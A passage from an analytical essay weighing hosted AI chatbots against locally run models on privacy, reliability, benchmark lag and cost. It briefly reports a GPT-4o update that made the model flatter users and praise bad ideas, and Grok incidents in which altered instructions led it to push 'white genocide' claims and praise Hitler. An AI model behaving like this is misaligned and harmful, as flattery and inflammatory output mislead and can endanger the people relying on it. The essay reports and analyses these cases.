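In a separate dispute, the publishers first asked to read 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI then resisted handing over even those, arguing that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. If that is right, the publishers would receive 20 million conversations in order to find about 2,000 relevant ones. Wang ordered the handover anyway. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she refused to reconsider because the chats were relevant and OpenAI would first remove identifying details.

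The removal seems to have been thorough. Syzov (2026) says in a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, that the sample arrived in December with so much blacked out that it was "unusable". By July 2026 the publishers were asking the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its search tools. According to Syzov, they also alleged that OpenAI had an internal database of about 78 million anonymised chats before the Times sued. If this is true, it supports the worry about pooled records better than the court order does, because nobody forced OpenAI to build the database.

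A local model would have kept a subscriber's chats out of the copyright dispute. She wasn't accused of anything, so the two companies had no reason to seek her laptop. Customers with zero-retention agreements were equally well protected, and a host that couldn't read the chats would have had little of use to hand over. But ordinary subscribers couldn't get a zero-retention agreement, and the order suspended the 30-day deletion rule that did cover them.

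Local storage helps much less if the lawsuit is about her. A court can order a person to produce files from her own computer, and once she expects a lawsuit she generally has to stop deleting anything relevant. OpenAI has lawyers to deal with such orders, while she would have to understand and obey the duty herself.

### Police demands

OpenAI allows itself to share personal data with authorities when the law requires it. It also allows this in other cases, including to prevent fraud, to protect the public, and when it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law.

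In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Federal agents were investigating the administrator of a child-abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts he had typed into ChatGPT. The agents asked OpenAI to identify whose account the prompts came from. Forbes also gave OpenAI's count for the second half of 2024, when governments asked for user information 71 times and the company provided information from 132 accounts. That is very few for a service of its size, although the count is two years old and ChatGPT has grown much larger since.

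Police can sometimes get a user's AI material without going to the provider. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work out a defence strategy. FBI agents found the resulting documents on devices they seized when they searched his home. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect them. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic had warned users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data.

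With a local model, Heppner could have answered the point about confidentiality, because he would have disclosed nothing to a company. But the model still wouldn't have been a lawyer, and the agents would still have taken his computer.

For an innocent person, the main benefit of running the model at home is that the police have to come to her for her conversations. They can't get them from a company without her knowledge, or ask a company to search everyone's prompts for a particular sentence. In return, she has to encrypt the disk and decide what to keep. She also has to know when to stop deleting, because destroying files during an investigation can itself be a crime.

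### Chats that became public

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that Google searches were turning up some conversations they had shared by creating a link and ticking a box to make them "discoverable". OpenAI removed the option after complaints. King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines index shared chats, with the user's name removed. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users pressed its share button.

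Many of those people probably thought they were sending a link to one friend. A local model has no share button, but someone who wants a friend to see an answer can still make the same mistake when copying it into an email or posting it somewhere. Telling search engines to ignore shared pages would have prevented nearly all of the harm and been far easier than moving everyone to local models.

Companies can also leak chats that nobody chose to share. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. No privacy setting would have helped these users, and a deletion rule would have protected only their older chats. People who ran DeepSeek's open-weight models at home had nothing in the database.

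### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), the company had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year. In the privacy policy it published on 30 April, OpenAI said for the first time that advertisers may tell it what people have bought, and that it shares some user information with marketing partners.

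As of May, ChatGPT showed ads to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. VPNCentral's *OpenAI’s public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test* reports that they appeared below answers and never in temporary chats. The September version of OpenAI's policy still covers personalised ads for Free and Go users and, according to ConductAtlas, now explicitly includes collecting their "ads history and interests". Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, wrote in August 2026 that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and would tell people if that changed.

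OpenAI now has a commercial reason to learn what its non-paying users might buy, which was a large part of what advocates such as Komoroske had feared. None of this evidence shows that an advertiser has influenced an answer.

In a California lawsuit over a more direct kind of disclosure, a ChatGPT user says OpenAI passed her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that she agreed to terms saying it may disclose prompts to third parties. The judge may or may not accept this defence, but it shows that a company can cite its privacy policy to justify sharing a user's data.

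A paid plan removes the ads, as a local model does, and costs much less than a new graphics card. However, OpenAI doesn't limit its clause about sharing information with marketing partners to the free and cheap plans. Users can opt out of that sharing too. Someone running a local model has no opt-outs to look for, as long as the app they run it in has no ads or trackers.

### When the model changes or disappears

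Users of hosted services have lost access to models they relied on, as well as privacy. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Some users complained that their routines no longer worked, and others, who had become attached to GPT-4o's manner, said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice this time, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that is hundreds of thousands of people.

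This incident fits the advocates' argument about control most closely, but nobody could have kept GPT-4o by running it locally, because OpenAI never published its weights. The people who missed it would have had to choose a different, downloadable model from the start, and they might not have liked it as much. A contract would have helped a little, since developers who paid to use GPT-4o through the API kept it in August 2025 when ChatGPT's users lost it, but a provider can retire models there too.

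Anyone who keeps a downloaded model for years also has to keep it working as operating systems and graphics cards change.

A hosted model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people and praise obviously bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the results of trials with ordinary users looked good, so the company released the update. It began to undo the update three days after the release.

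A downloaded model can't change overnight like this, but its faults last longer. OpenAI could correct its mistake for everyone within days, whereas a local model that flatters its owner will continue until she notices, and people aren't good at noticing flattery. Such flattery may do serious harm. Cox mentions lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several suicides. A personal model that keeps learning from its owner's approval could become sycophantic for the same reason, with no expert testers to say that it feels off.

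Two incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok came from its instructions, the hidden text that a company puts in front of every conversation. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and began publishing the instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and said that old instructions, including one telling the chatbot not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, had been active for 16 hours.

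With a local model, the user writes these instructions, or can at least read and change them. That would have prevented both episodes in her own use, but it wouldn't have kept the public posts off X. It also doesn't remove any opinions the maker trained into the weights, which are much harder to find than a sentence in a text file. Publishing the instructions, as xAI did after the first episode, lets hosted users see some of what local users can see but doesn't let them refuse a change, and it didn't prevent the second episode.

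### Losing access

Providers also decide who may be a customer. In June 2025 the makers of Windsurf, a programming tool, said Anthropic had cut off most of their direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. OpenAI had started blocking API traffic from China in 2024.

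In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people use their Claude subscriptions to run outside tools such as OpenClaw, an assistant program that can also connect to Muse Glimmer. Subscribers could still use Claude with these tools if they paid for each use, which costs heavy users much more.

Local models protect users from being cut off by a provider, as advocates promise. The Apache 2.0 licence on Muse Glimmer is irrevocable, so once someone has downloaded the model, Meta can't take it back over her employer, country or choice of software. Some cut-offs benefit everyone else, though, such as when a provider bans a spammer.

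A business could get part of this protection from a contract with a long notice period, or by keeping its software compatible with several providers. Either would have helped Windsurf. But neither helps much if all the leading American providers exclude the same country. A Chinese-owned company that wants a model nobody can switch off needs its own copy of the weights and staff who can fix the server at any hour.

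### How common are these harms?

Records like these can show that something happened at least once, but they are very poor evidence of how often it happens. Most of the incidents here became known because someone sued, leaked documents or noticed an odd search result. A large share involve OpenAI, which may be because it behaves worse than its competitors, or because it has the most users and the Times is suing it. A smaller company that reads every chat would not appear here if it had attracted no lawsuits, leaks or press attention.

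The comparison with local models is even harder. If *N* people use a hosted service, and each year there is a probability *p* of a leak that exposes all of them, the expected number of victims per year is *pN*. If they all used local models instead, and each had a yearly probability *q* of losing their chats to a thief, a virus or a nosy relative, the expected number would be *qN*. The comparison therefore depends on whether *p* is larger than *q*. News reports can't settle that, because they cover nearly all of the big leaks and almost none of the small ones. If one local user in a thousand loses their chats each year, a million users will suffer a thousand losses, and probably none will be reported.

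## Benchmark tests of what a personal computer can run

A model on the woman's own computer keeps her kidney letter away from OpenAI, but that helps her little if the model misreads it. Raffel expects local models to be good enough for most work soon, while Goedecke expects people to want something better by then. Benchmarks can settle part of this disagreement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can give the same tasks to a small model and a large one.

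### How far behind is a gaming computer?

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how long it takes before a model that fits on one gaming graphics card matches the best model in the world. A model qualified if the card could hold all its weights at about four bits each, plus everything else it needs while running:

memory needed = weights + working memory for the text + about 2 GB for software

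At this compression, a weight takes 0.54 bytes on average, so 27 billion weights take 14.6 gigabytes. The program also uses working memory to store intermediate results for each token so it doesn't have to recompute them. Seven gigabytes of working memory is enough for about 8,000 tokens and brings the total to 21.6 gigabytes, which fits on Nvidia's 24-gigabyte RTX 4090. Epoch AI set its limits at 28 billion parameters for that card and 40 billion for the newer, 32-gigabyte RTX 5090.

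The researchers then collected published scores for the best qualifying models on four measures, fitted a line to their progress, and calculated how far it lagged behind the line for frontier models.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
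| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes the first two | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. But by July 2025 the best hosted model, Grok 4, had reached 87%.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The long lag on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) describes a newer case. Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model, beats Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks, but it ranked lower in the first independent test of real coding work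 because it read the code and never edited a file.

The memory rule is also out of date, and can now overestimate or underestimate the size of model that fits. Models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens, and Epoch AI calculates that the working memory then grows to about 16 gigabytes. By the same formula, the 24-gigabyte card then has room for a model of only 11 billion parameters, though there are ways to shrink the working memory.

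Developers have found ways to fit larger models into limited memory. Muse Glimmer is slightly over the 28-billion-parameter limit, but its compressed version runs on a 24-gigabyte card. Alibaba's latest Qwen 4 model has 57 billion parameters, but 20 billion of them belong to a lookup table that can stay on the computer's solid-state drive, according to Downing (2026) in *Alibaba’s latest Qwen 4 model lowers the barrier for local AI*. With the table stored there, the four-bit version needs 21 to 25 gigabytes of graphics and ordinary memory combined.

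### The four-month lag of open-weight models

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a smaller figure, which measures a different gap and so does not update the first. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model of *any* size with the best closed models, whose weights companies keep to themselves. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, open-weight models were behind by an average of four months, or 8 points.

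Four months is a generous estimate because of how the researchers handled uncertainty in the scores. They recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

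For a home user, size is the bigger problem. Kimi K2.6, among the top open-weight models that spring, has a trillion parameters, according to the blog Intelligibberish (2026). At 0.54 bytes each, they take 540 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill the memory of 17 RTX 5090s. A business with its own servers or someone who rents a large enough machine can keep the lag to four months, but someone with a gaming computer can't.

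The same index gives a rough estimate of how far models that run on a home computer lag behind. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, which is small enough for the 32-gigabyte card. Epoch AI gives it 144.9 points, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has 147.3. By scores alone, a model of this size was at least ten months behind, compared with six months for open-weight models in general. Qwen's score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151 points, so the true lag could be quite different.

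Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing its research on the subject, includes no newer study of gaming cards, but it does include two results from later in 2026 on particular skills. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture in September, and six to seven months behind at hacking in October.

General indices suggest that large open-weight models are catching up faster than they used to. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models matched the first leading closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. A newer open model, Kimi K3, may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their set of benchmarks. They still use Fable for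 daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

A home computer may trail well behind even these models. Osman (2026), an enthusiast for local AI, predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 will run something as capable as GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model of June 2026, in roughly 18 months. Using another index, yaroslavvb (2026) finds in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. If both are right, a gaming computer will reach the level of GPT-5.4 nearly two years after that model's release. This lag is much longer than the 6 to 12 months in the 2025 study, and nobody has yet measured which figure is more accurate for today's models.

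### What share of questions can a local model answer?

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how often a local model like the woman's will fail, which can't be worked out from a lag in months. The team, mostly at Stanford, gave more than a million questions to over 20 local models from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. Half a million were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat collection. Another half a million were reasoning questions, mostly in science and mathematics, and about 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

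The team defined "local" differently from Epoch AI. Some models use only some of their parameters to produce each token, and the team included any model that used at most 20 billion at a time. These active parameters largely determine a model's speed, but the computer still has to store the rest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b therefore counts as local, although it has about 120 billion parameters in total and the team ran it on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory.

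For the exams, the researchers checked whether the model had picked the right option. For the reasoning questions, another language model compared the answer with a reference answer. Chats usually have no single right answer, so a judge model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large, strong open-weight model from 2025, and a win or a tie counted as a success. Saad-Falcon and colleagues name GPT-4o as the judge in one passage and Qwen3-235B itself in another. They did not ask the people who had written the prompts to rate the replies.

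The headline figure, that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions, counts a question as handled if *any* of the models got it right. This is a much easier test than any one user's model faces. If 20 models guessed blindly and independently at a question with ten options, at least one would be right with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real models weren't guessing, but a user can't know in advance which of the 20 models will be right. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on about 71% of the questions, Qwen3-14B on 60%, and Qwen3-4B on about 50%.

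The results also vary a lot by type of question. In this comparison, gpt-oss-20b is the model that would fit on a gaming card.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro (hosted) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat prompts | 89.5% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| Reasoning questions | 77.9% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 87.4% | 78.3% | 73.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 66.5% | 55.3% | 48.9% |

On everyday chats, the 128-gigabyte machine performs about as well as Google's hosted model, which is good evidence for Raffel's argument. The mix of prompts helps, because almost half of those in WildChat concern arts, entertainment and media, where local models do well. They do worse on technical work. At least one local model answered correctly on only about 41% of the reasoning questions on architecture and engineering.

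The woman's question about her kidneys falls somewhere in between. On healthcare prompts, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 89% of the WildChat chats, 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 48% of the graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA. Explaining a letter is probably closest to the chats, since the letter contains most of the facts. But the judge was also a language model, and it might miss the same medical errors as gpt-oss-120b.

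The best local model succeeded on 23% of the questions in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 71% in 2025. Some of the last increase came from a bigger machine, because the team used a 24-gigabyte card for 2023 and the 128-gigabyte Mac for 2025. Still, gpt-oss-20b averaged 67% across the four sets, so most of the improvement reached smaller machines as well. All these models are now more than a year old, and current local models would presumably do better, as would current hosted ones.

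### What compression costs

Most people have to compress a model to run it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, on 10,000 questions from each of three sets. Each reduction in precision lowered scores by about 2.5 percentage points. Qwen3-14B's score on SuperGPQA fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 52.0% at 8 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits.

Meta reports a much smaller loss for Muse Glimmer, 1.0% on average. Better rounding methods may explain part of the difference, and SuperGPQA is especially hard.

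Compression may also make the lag on a gaming card slightly longer than Epoch AI's figures. Epoch's rule assumes four-bit weights, but the scores came from published evaluations, which may have used the uncompressed models. The best score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 49% to about 85% between May 2024 and August 2025, or roughly 2.4 points a month. At that rate, a 5-point drop from compression, the same as Qwen3-14B's on SuperGPQA, would add about two months to the lag, while a 1-point drop would add less than two weeks.

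A large model stored at low precision can still be a better download than a small one stored at high precision. Qwen3-14B at four bits takes up about as much memory as Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, and it scored slightly higher on SuperGPQA (49.0% versus 48.5%).

Compression stops working at some point. Bonsai 2 is a version of Qwen3.8-27B in which each weight can take only three values, so the model fits in a 7.2-gigabyte file. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, found it 1.8 times as fast as the four-bit version, but it got only 12 of his 47 test cases right, while the four-bit version got 19. All the additional errors were the same mistake in the same field. This is a tiny test by one blogger, but it shows how compression can ruin one ability while leaving others intact.

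### Long tasks, long documents and remembered facts

Two models that look almost equal in conversation can differ widely as AI agents. A chat answer takes one step, but an agent that fixes a bug or books a trip may take a hundred, and it can make a mistake at any of them. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 97% per step, the probability drops to 22%.

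In April 2026, the home-sized model Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, according to the blog Neoteric (2026). The writer calls this an inflection point because the gap had been more than 25 points a year earlier. But Qwen still failed on 23% of the bugs, nearly twice as many as Claude.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a small test of agents, with 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 80 command-line tasks. They ran the same open-weight models in compressed form on the 128-gigabyte Mac and on data-centre hardware. The Mac versions scored only about 2 points lower, but the best of them completed just 14% of the GAIA tasks and 38% of the command-line ones. The models failed most of the tasks in the data centre too, so running them locally explains little of their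 poor performance. The team didn't test a closed model on these tasks and describes the experiment as a sanity check.

Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026), two members of the team, wrote in May 2026 in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* that local models now handle chat and simple retrieval nearly as well as hosted ones. They concede that hosted models are still better for coding and for agents that use a web browser, although they think local models are the future for most personal uses.

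Neither main study tested long documents. The gaming-card study assumed about 8,000 tokens of text, and the Stanford study excluded prompts longer than 32,000 characters. Ten years of hospital letters might exceed these limits, though a single letter fits easily.

In an earlier project called Minions, a small local model failed at questions about long documents that a hosted frontier model answered well. Saad-Falcon and Narayan attribute the failures to the length of the text and to instructions with many steps. In their solution, the hosted model breaks the question into small tasks, and the local model does each one on a short piece of the document and sends the results back to be combined. This recovered 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy. The documents stay on the user's computer, but the question and the partial answers go to the provider, which some people want to avoid. The researchers have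 also built a version that uses confidential computing.

Factual recall is harder to test separately. A model's knowledge is in its weights, so a small model probably has room for fewer facts. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA come closest to testing this, though they also test reasoning. gpt-oss-20b scored 14 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMLU-Pro and 18 points below it on SuperGPQA, compared with 12 on chats and 11 on reasoning questions. The gaps are wider on the two exams, as one would expect if small models know less, but the differences are small. Retrieval can supply missing facts when the user has a document that contains them.

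### Good enough for what?

By December 2026 people were making Raffel's claim about specific models. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026), an article on a Japanese site about local AI, discusses the argument that Qwen3.8-27B and similar models now perform well enough for everyday work. Whether they do depends on whether the work only has to meet a fixed standard or has to beat an opponent.

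Suppose the best local model always matches the frontier of *d* months ago. Once a frontier model can do a task that needs a fixed level of ability, a home computer can do it *d* months later and from then on. In a contest with someone who uses a frontier model, the local user's disadvantage is how much the frontier improved during those *d* months. This gap never closes if progress is steady, and it grows if progress speeds up, even while *d* stays the same.

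Explaining the kidney letter is a fixed task, because the letter doesn't get harder when OpenAI releases a new model. The chat results suggest that a good local model can already do it most of the time. It's not entirely clear how reliable the model needs to be, since a better one might make a dangerous mistake in one letter in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, and she may care about that difference. But once a model meets her standard, she can keep using it for years, even as better ones come out. The same is true of Lopez's news summaries.

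A small software company might search its own code for security holes with a model on an office PC, to avoid sending the code to anyone. It has to find the holes before attackers do, and attackers can use any model they can get. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates the gap between open-weight and closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of this kind.

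GLM-5.2 is far too large for the office PC, so the company is further behind than that. Even GLM-5.2 was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. AISI points out that the lag of open-weight models helps defenders, because people with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix security holes before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. A company that insists on a local model gives up this head start and may also have a weaker model than attackers who rent a server for a big open-weight one. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

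Public comparisons also understate how far open-weight models trail companies' internal models, because unreleased models have no public scores. Epoch AI gives this as one reason why its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. The other is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare their models for. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 before releasing it. They assume that training of Anthropic's Mythos ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable. If an open-weight model matches a closed one that was released four months earlier after a 114-day wait, the company will have had an equally good model for nearly eight months.

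For privacy, a person usually needs a model that is good enough for a fixed task, so the objection that local models aren't capable enough gets weaker every year. In Raffel's argument about income, though, a worker competes with the model her employer can rent. Her home-sized model starts out months behind it, and her own data has to make up the difference.

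## Calculations of cost and energy

An answer from a model running at home usually costs more than the same model's answer from a data centre, even when the model is good enough for the task. A home computer does a great deal of work for one person that a server can do once for dozens of people.

### How fast can one computer answer one person?

To produce a token, a computer fetches the model's weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. It can't start on the next token until it has this one, so it fetches the weights again every time. With a single user, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, which sets a limit:

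tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, limits how fast a model can generate tokens. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 27 billion parameters stored at four bits, or half a byte, each, the processor must read 13.5 gigabytes per token, so a laptop that reads 150 gigabytes a second can't exceed about 11 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model keeps most of its weights in separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. With 3 billion active parameters at the same precision, the processor reads 1.5 gigabytes per token, and the same laptop can reach 100 tokens a second.

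A 500-token answer about the letter would take the dense model at least 45 seconds and the other model 5 seconds. If the models first wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, she would wait half an hour for the dense model and a little over three minutes for the other.

Measured speeds fit the formula fairly well for large model files and badly for small ones. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *Silicon Showdown*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, which reads 1,792 gigabytes a second. At 16 bits the limit is 112 tokens a second, and they measured 92. At four bits the limit rises to 448, but they measured only 151, probably because other delays matter more when there is less to read. The formula also leaves out the conversation's working memory, which slows long conversations. Speeds can exceed the limit if a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single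 reading.

A model that doesn't quite fit on the graphics card runs much more slowly. If 8 gigabytes of its weights have to come from the computer's ordinary memory for each token, at 64 gigabytes a second, the model can't generate more than 8 tokens a second, however fast the card is. Javat and Kazakov found that this kind of overflow cut speed by more than 90%.

Raffel calls it a "happy accident" that memory is the bottleneck for a single user. Ordinary computers have far less arithmetic power than a data centre, but one person's chat doesn't need much.

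### Sharing one reading of the weights

A data centre can read the weights once and use them to compute the next token for many users, which is called batching. This works because each user's next token depends on her own last one but not on anybody else's. With 64 users, the server reads the same 13.5 gigabytes and produces 64 tokens instead of one.

Goedecke writes that serving hundreds of users together costs essentially as much time and power as serving one. That is a little too generous. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and raised the batch from 1 to 64. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, and the energy per question fell from 6,449 to 548 joules, a twelvefold saving. (A joule is one watt for one second.)

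In theory, batching should help mixture-of-experts models less, because different users' tokens need different experts. Suppose a model has 128 experts and picks 8 for each token. One user's token needs 1/16 of them. If the choices are random, 64 users' tokens need

1 − (15/16)⁶⁴ ≈ 98%

of them between them. The server therefore reads almost 16 times as much as for one user. It gets 64 tokens for that, so the reading per token falls about fourfold, compared with 64-fold for a dense model.

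However, the only mixture-of-experts model that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b, gained the most from batching. Its energy efficiency rose almost 20-fold, compared with 11- to 12-fold for two dense models. Besides the energy needed to read weights, a big chip uses a lot of power just by being switched on, and perhaps this model left more of the chip idle when it served one person.

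Another comparison, in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), fits the theory better. On busy servers, a dense model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a model of similar total size with 3 billion active parameters. For a single user, the second model would read roughly a tenth as many parameters from memory per token. Having few active parameters therefore probably saves a larger share of energy at home than in a data centre, which is a good reason to choose such a model for a laptop.

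### What a million tokens cost

Hosts charge by the million tokens, so it helps to put a home machine's price in the same unit:

cost per million tokens = price of machine ÷ millions of tokens it produces in its lifetime

A $3,000 machine that generates 50 tokens a second for one hour a day produces about 263 million tokens in four years, at roughly $11.40 per million. Running continuously, it would produce 24 times as many, at $0.48 per million. Neither figure includes electricity.

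New machines for this purpose can cost twice as much. The best of the new RTX Spark laptops, which have up to 128 gigabytes of memory, cost up to $6,000 (Ackerman, 2026, *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*). If such a laptop reads memory about as fast as Apple's M4 Pro (273 gigabytes a second), it could run a dense 27-billion-parameter model at about 20 tokens a second. A model with 3 billion active parameters might reach 100 tokens a second, allowing for the delays that slow small models.

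For comparison, OpenRouter's *Qwen* page listed five hosts for Qwen3.8-27B in early September 2026, charging $0.45 to $2.30 per million output tokens. Its *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* page listed prices of $0.11 to $1.80 in August for that model, which has 3 billion active parameters.

| Machine and model | One hour a day | Never idle | Hosted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 machine, 50 tokens a second | $11.40 | $0.48 | Depends on the model |
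| $6,000 laptop, dense 27B model, 20 tokens a second | $57 | $2.38 | $0.45 to $2.30 |
| $6,000 laptop, 3B active parameters, 100 tokens a second | $11.40 | $0.48 | $0.11 to $1.80 |

With the dense model, the laptop can't match the price of the most expensive of those five hosts, even if it runs day and night for four years. With the smaller number of active parameters, it would match a host that charges $0.90 if it were used for nearly 13 hours a day.

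The comparison is imperfect because hosts also charge for input, although the five hosts of the 27B model charged only $0.04 to $0.15 per million input tokens. A cheaper host may also run a more compressed version of the model, so $0.45 and $2.30 may not buy answers of the same quality. Doubleword charges $3.00 for immediate output from Qwen3.8-27B and $1.50 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours, presumably because it can then fill its batches at quiet times.

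If the woman's letter takes 1,500 tokens and the answer 500, the most expensive of those hosts would charge her about an eighth of a cent. For the price of the laptop, she could send nearly five million such letters. The laptop won't save her money, but she has a good reason to buy it if she doesn't want a host to read the letter.

### When a home machine pays off

If she already owns the machine, she pays only for electricity. A gaming PC that draws 450 watts while producing 50 tokens a second would use 2.5 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, which cost about $0.43 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is about as much as the cheapest host charges for the 27B model, and much less than the other hosts charge. A laptop that draws 50 watts at the same speed, running a model with few active parameters, would use about $0.05 of electricity per million tokens.

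Even someone who has to buy a computer should count only the extra cost. Ackerman points out that the RTX Spark laptops should also be good for games and creative work. For a buyer who would have spent $2,000 on a laptop anyway, the extra cost of running the model locally is $4,000.

Goedecke estimates that power for a home set-up costs $50 to $300 a month. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the gaming PC would cost $55 a month if it ran nonstop and a little over $2 if it ran for an hour a day. His range fits an enthusiast with several graphics cards better than someone who asks about letters.

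Most people pay for hosted models by subscription, which Ackerman puts at $20 to $200 a month. A $6,000 laptop comes to $125 a month over four years. The laptop therefore saves money for someone who would otherwise keep the most expensive plan, as long as a weaker model can do the same work, but it costs far more than the cheapest plan.

Ackerman expects subscription prices to creep up or allowances to shrink. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a steep rise in the cost of Copilot, a coding assistant whose older plans count one request to an expensive model as several. From 1 June 2026, those plans counted a request to Claude Opus as 27 instead of 3, and one to GPT-5.4 mini as 6 instead of a third. The writer works on llamafile, a program for running local models, and admits to having a stake.

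But people who use open-weight models can also escape a price rise by changing hosts. Any company may offer the same weights, so hosts have to compete. The day after Qwen3.8-27B came out in August, OpenRouter listed only one host for it, at $3.20 per million output tokens. Three weeks later, all five hosts in the comparison above charged less. Someone who is mainly worried about rising prices should probably try changing hosts before buying a machine.

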